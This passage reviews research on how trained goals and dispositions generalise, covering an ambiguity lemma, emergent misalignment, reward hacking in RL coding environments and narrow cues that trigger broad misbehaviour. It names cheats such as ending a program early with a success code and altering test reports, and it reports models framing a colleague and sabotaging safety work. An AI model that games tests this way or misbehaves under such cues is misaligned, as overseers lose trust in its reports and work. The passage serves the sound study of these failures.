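Predictions based only on the last goal were poor because earlier goals persisted. Knowing the order of the goals improved predictions little overall, though it mattered when the goals shared a feature. The method also predicted two-stage agents reasonably well after being fitted only to one-stage agents, so it had captured something about how goals form rather than merely summarising the data.

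Agents trained on more features pursued more kinds of object, but the training apparently broadened what they pursued by adding separate attractions, much like the mixture of narrow motives in Mallen and Shlegeris's account. However, the agents never learned several tasks at once, whereas in mixed training, later updates could correct a preference that does badly in some of the tasks. Brown and Young also used only one network design and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once.

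### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the general problem as a lemma. Let U be the goal that training rewards, Ũ some other goal, and S the set of situations used in training. Training is ambiguous between the two goals if they have the same optimal policies in every training situation:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U]=\arg\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U]\quad\text{for every }\sigma\in S$$

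Suppose also that in some situation outside S, every optimal policy for Ũ scores very badly on U. The lemma is that if a training method may produce any agent that behaves optimally in S, it may produce one that competently pursues Ũ outside S.

This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it shows which added environments can resolve the ambiguity. A million more CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end won't distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of moving right, but one level with the coin elsewhere will. Similarly, adding more programming environments won't resolve the ambiguity if they all run hidden tests.

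The lemma does not give the probability that the wrong goal will emerge. It assumes that training does not favor some optimal agents over others, but real training does, as the choice of the yellow gem shows. Removing the ambiguity does not guarantee the right goal either. The maze agents kept relying on location even when it was an imperfect guide during training.

Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to honesty. Suppose a human engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and an AI earns reward for giving the same label. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training, an AI that reports its own beliefs and one that predicts the engineer's label earn the same reward. They will give different answers on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. Training on such code would favour the AI that predicts the label, because the honest AI would lose reward whenever the engineer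 was wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's mistakes in training are learnable, every optimal agent will imitate the evaluator. Harder and more varied tasks can therefore push a model towards its evaluator's opinions when the evaluator can't judge the tasks reliably.

### From cheating on tests to wider misalignment

A language model's disposition, such as a tendency to be honest or to cheat, may depend heavily on pretraining. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code that no user had asked for. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. This is evidence that a disposition can spread far beyond the training task, but the training was supervised rather than reinforcement learning, and the examples were chosen to be bad.

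In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether RL in the company's own production environments could have a similar effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe the design. The model first learned ways to cheat on programming tests, either from synthetic documents in its training data or from the prompt. RL then rewarded it for passing tests in environments where the cheats worked. One cheat ended the program early with a code that signalled success, and another altered the test report. Models that discovered the cheats later behaved badly in unrelated tests. The documents alone did not have this effect.

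Anthropic then gave such models ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misalignment fell to zero in tests that resembled chats, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. Testing only conversations would have missed the remaining misalignment.

A more effective remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to describe hacking as acceptable in the prompts used during RL. This reduced the later misalignment by 75% to 90%. The result suggests that whether cheating leads to wider misalignment depends on what the cheating implies about the model, since a model that cheats with permission isn't betraying anyone.

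### Attempts to reproduce the effect

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. All four usually learned to cheat when the prompt contained both a description of the cheats and an instruction not to use them. When the models could learn about the cheats only from synthetic documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models did not.

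The wider effects were uneven. In one run, Olmo 7B framed a colleague in 65% of attempts at a test that allowed this, but its misalignment rate on the other three tests was only 2.5% to 5.5%. A control run in which cheating was impossible also became slightly more misaligned, so it is unclear how much of the misalignment came from cheating. The evidence that cheating contributed was stronger for Olmo 32B, whose average misalignment rate rose significantly above its control's. Telling the model that cheating was permitted did not clearly help, and in the one model tested, misalignment on two of the tests was highest with such prompts.

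Golechha and colleagues suggest that three cheats may be too few, because a model can memorise them. A large variety might force it to learn a general tendency to seek reward, which could be more closely tied to a misaligned character. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) partly tested this in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* by training GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a diverse set of coding environments that allowed cheating. Both models learned to cheat, kept cheating in environments with a different structure, and sought reward more than before, but they did not become egregiously misaligned. These results are consistent with variety producing a general tendency to seek reward, but count against a close tie between that tendency and a misaligned character. A matching run with only a few cheats would be needed to show that variety made the cheating general.

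EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. In many variations of RL, Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to use the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. The two models were about equally skilled at finding new exploits, but GPT-OSS was much more disposed to use them. This is probably the clearest evidence in language models that skills and dispositions can spread separately.

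### Broad misbehaviour with a narrow trigger

The difference between chats and agentic tasks in Anthropic's models may be an example of a common pattern. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when asked what to do about boredom on a fishing trip, but never when asked about a road trip.

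They also mixed insecure code with examples of a helpful and harmless assistant. The rate of misaligned answers to standard questions stayed below 0.4% even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. But with only 20% insecure code, asking for the answer as a Python string raised the rate to 22.3%. The bad answers under this prompt concerned all sorts of subjects, so the disposition had broad effects even though it became active only under narrow conditions.

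Good examples from other contexts thus seem to have left the bad disposition in place but made it depend on a cue, much as Betley's account of split personas predicts for RL.

The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and RL may leave less misalignment for the training instruction to trigger. When GPT-4.1 trained on bad answers it had written itself, as a model does in RL, the original training instruction triggered misalignment in 11.6% of its answers, compared with 21.6% when it trained on another model's bad answers. Dubiński and colleagues also found that including written reasoning in the training data reduced the effect. Both differences may help explain why inoculation worked well for Anthropic. But part of the 75% to 90% reduction could still reflect misalignment that Anthropic's tests failed to trigger, since the instruction that prevents a disposition from spreading can also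 become the cue that triggers it.

### Rewarding beneficial traits

If bad dispositions can spread from a narrow task, good ones may too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They generated realistic conversations to test 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, in 12 subjects such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. The researchers then used RL to train one model on a mix of 5% these conversations and 95% standard training data, and a comparison model on standard data alone, with the same amount of compute.

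The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of alignment, safety and benefit to users, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. The model improved on 14 of 16 evaluations based on real user traffic, but by a smaller average of 3.6 points.

In a stricter test of transfer, all the added conversations were about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The gain on a test derived from the work on emergent misalignment was small and could easily be due to chance.

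The gains depended on the reward, not just the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, while seven did with the original reward. Refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats, but this can't explain the gains. When the researchers compared only cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

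Some of the improvement may reflect a better strategy more than a better disposition. The added conversations also raised scores on graduate-level science questions from 71.5% to 76.2% and on a set of software tasks from 23.4% to 30.5%. A habit of checking what the evidence supports would help with those tasks and also make a model appear more honest.

The traits also seem to have made the model harder to steer toward bad behavior. A prompt to give poor medical guidance lowered the comparison model's average score on health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the trait-trained model's score only from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt that encouraged careful guidance affected both models about equally.

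Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice. The trait-trained model's score on the general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without any RL. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the two fell by similar amounts (0.31 and 0.35), so the trait-trained model learned the bad advice but misbehaved less elsewhere. However, Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of any RL might have given the same protection, because the other model had skipped this RL stage.

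Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment evaluations were only weakly correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.107. That is more than chance would produce, but low enough that a model could be honest in one setting and not in another. These results don't support treating alignment as a single trait that training can raise or lower.

### A selected pattern or a familiar character

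There are two main explanations for why a disposition spreads. The first is that training selects for it because it earns reward in many of the training environments. The second is that pretraining has already taught the model to imitate many kinds of character, and rewarding something a character would do makes the model more likely to imitate that character. The model then also picks up the character's other behaviours, even if they never earned reward.

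The second explanation fits emergent misalignment better. Programming tests don't reward framing a colleague, and cheating in programming environments led to such behaviour in only some models. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that Anthropic's models began to show other misalignment, including attempts to sabotage safety work, at about the point in training when they learned to cheat. Describing the cheating as permitted also changed how it generalised, although the reward was the same either way.

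*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* suggests why a model can develop a general character even when it is trained on only one task. The researchers showed that a model can learn a narrow bad habit, such as giving wrong medical advice, without becoming generally misaligned, but they had to penalise changes in its behaviour on other subjects. The general solution was more efficient, because it fitted the narrow training data better, and it was less sensitive to small disturbances. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* reports that the narrow model became generally misaligned when training continued without the penalty. In a talk on this work, Soligo (2025) added that the general solution has a greater effect on the model's predictions of pretraining text.

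Here a general pattern beat a narrow one without any variety in the training tasks. Its advantage came from the implicit prior, since pretraining had apparently made the general solution easy to strengthen. The two explanations are therefore compatible. A familiar character may start with an advantage, and reward may then determine whether that advantage lasts.

Selection seems to explain reward-seeking better. Reward-seeking grew during o3's long RL run, and a contributor to OpenAI's metagaming study, discussing Yudelson and Ivanov's results, pointed out that o3 had never adopted a misaligned persona in its reasoning, even when it acted badly. Yudelson and Ivanov's models also sought reward more without becoming malicious. But pretraining text contains many characters who care about scores, such as students taking exams, so these results don't rule out that the models adopted a familiar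 character.

OpenAI's health experiment fits both accounts. Both models used the same standard data for 95% of their training, so the added health conversations gave the health-trained model no extra reward for honest programming. Its improvement in honest programming could come from a more honest character. It could also come from a habit that the health conversations rewarded directly, such as admitting that it can't do what the user asks, which also helps with impossible programming tasks.

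It would help separate the explanations if researchers changed what a model associates with cheating before training it with RL. They would train one copy of a base model on documents that link cheating on tests with malice, and another on documents that treat it as a harmless game. Both copies would then go through the same RL until they cheated equally often and earned equal reward. If only the first copy became misaligned in unrelated evaluations, selection by reward could not explain the difference, because reward had favoured the same behaviour in both.

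A second experiment would reward a disposition that matches no familiar character, such as trying to finish every task with an even number of files. Researchers would reward it in 1, 10 or 100 kinds of environment, keeping the total number of rollouts fixed. If it spread to new environments only after training in many, that would be good evidence that variety can select for general motivations. If it never spread, while honesty or malice spread from a single environment, pretraining would probably explain why those dispositions spread.
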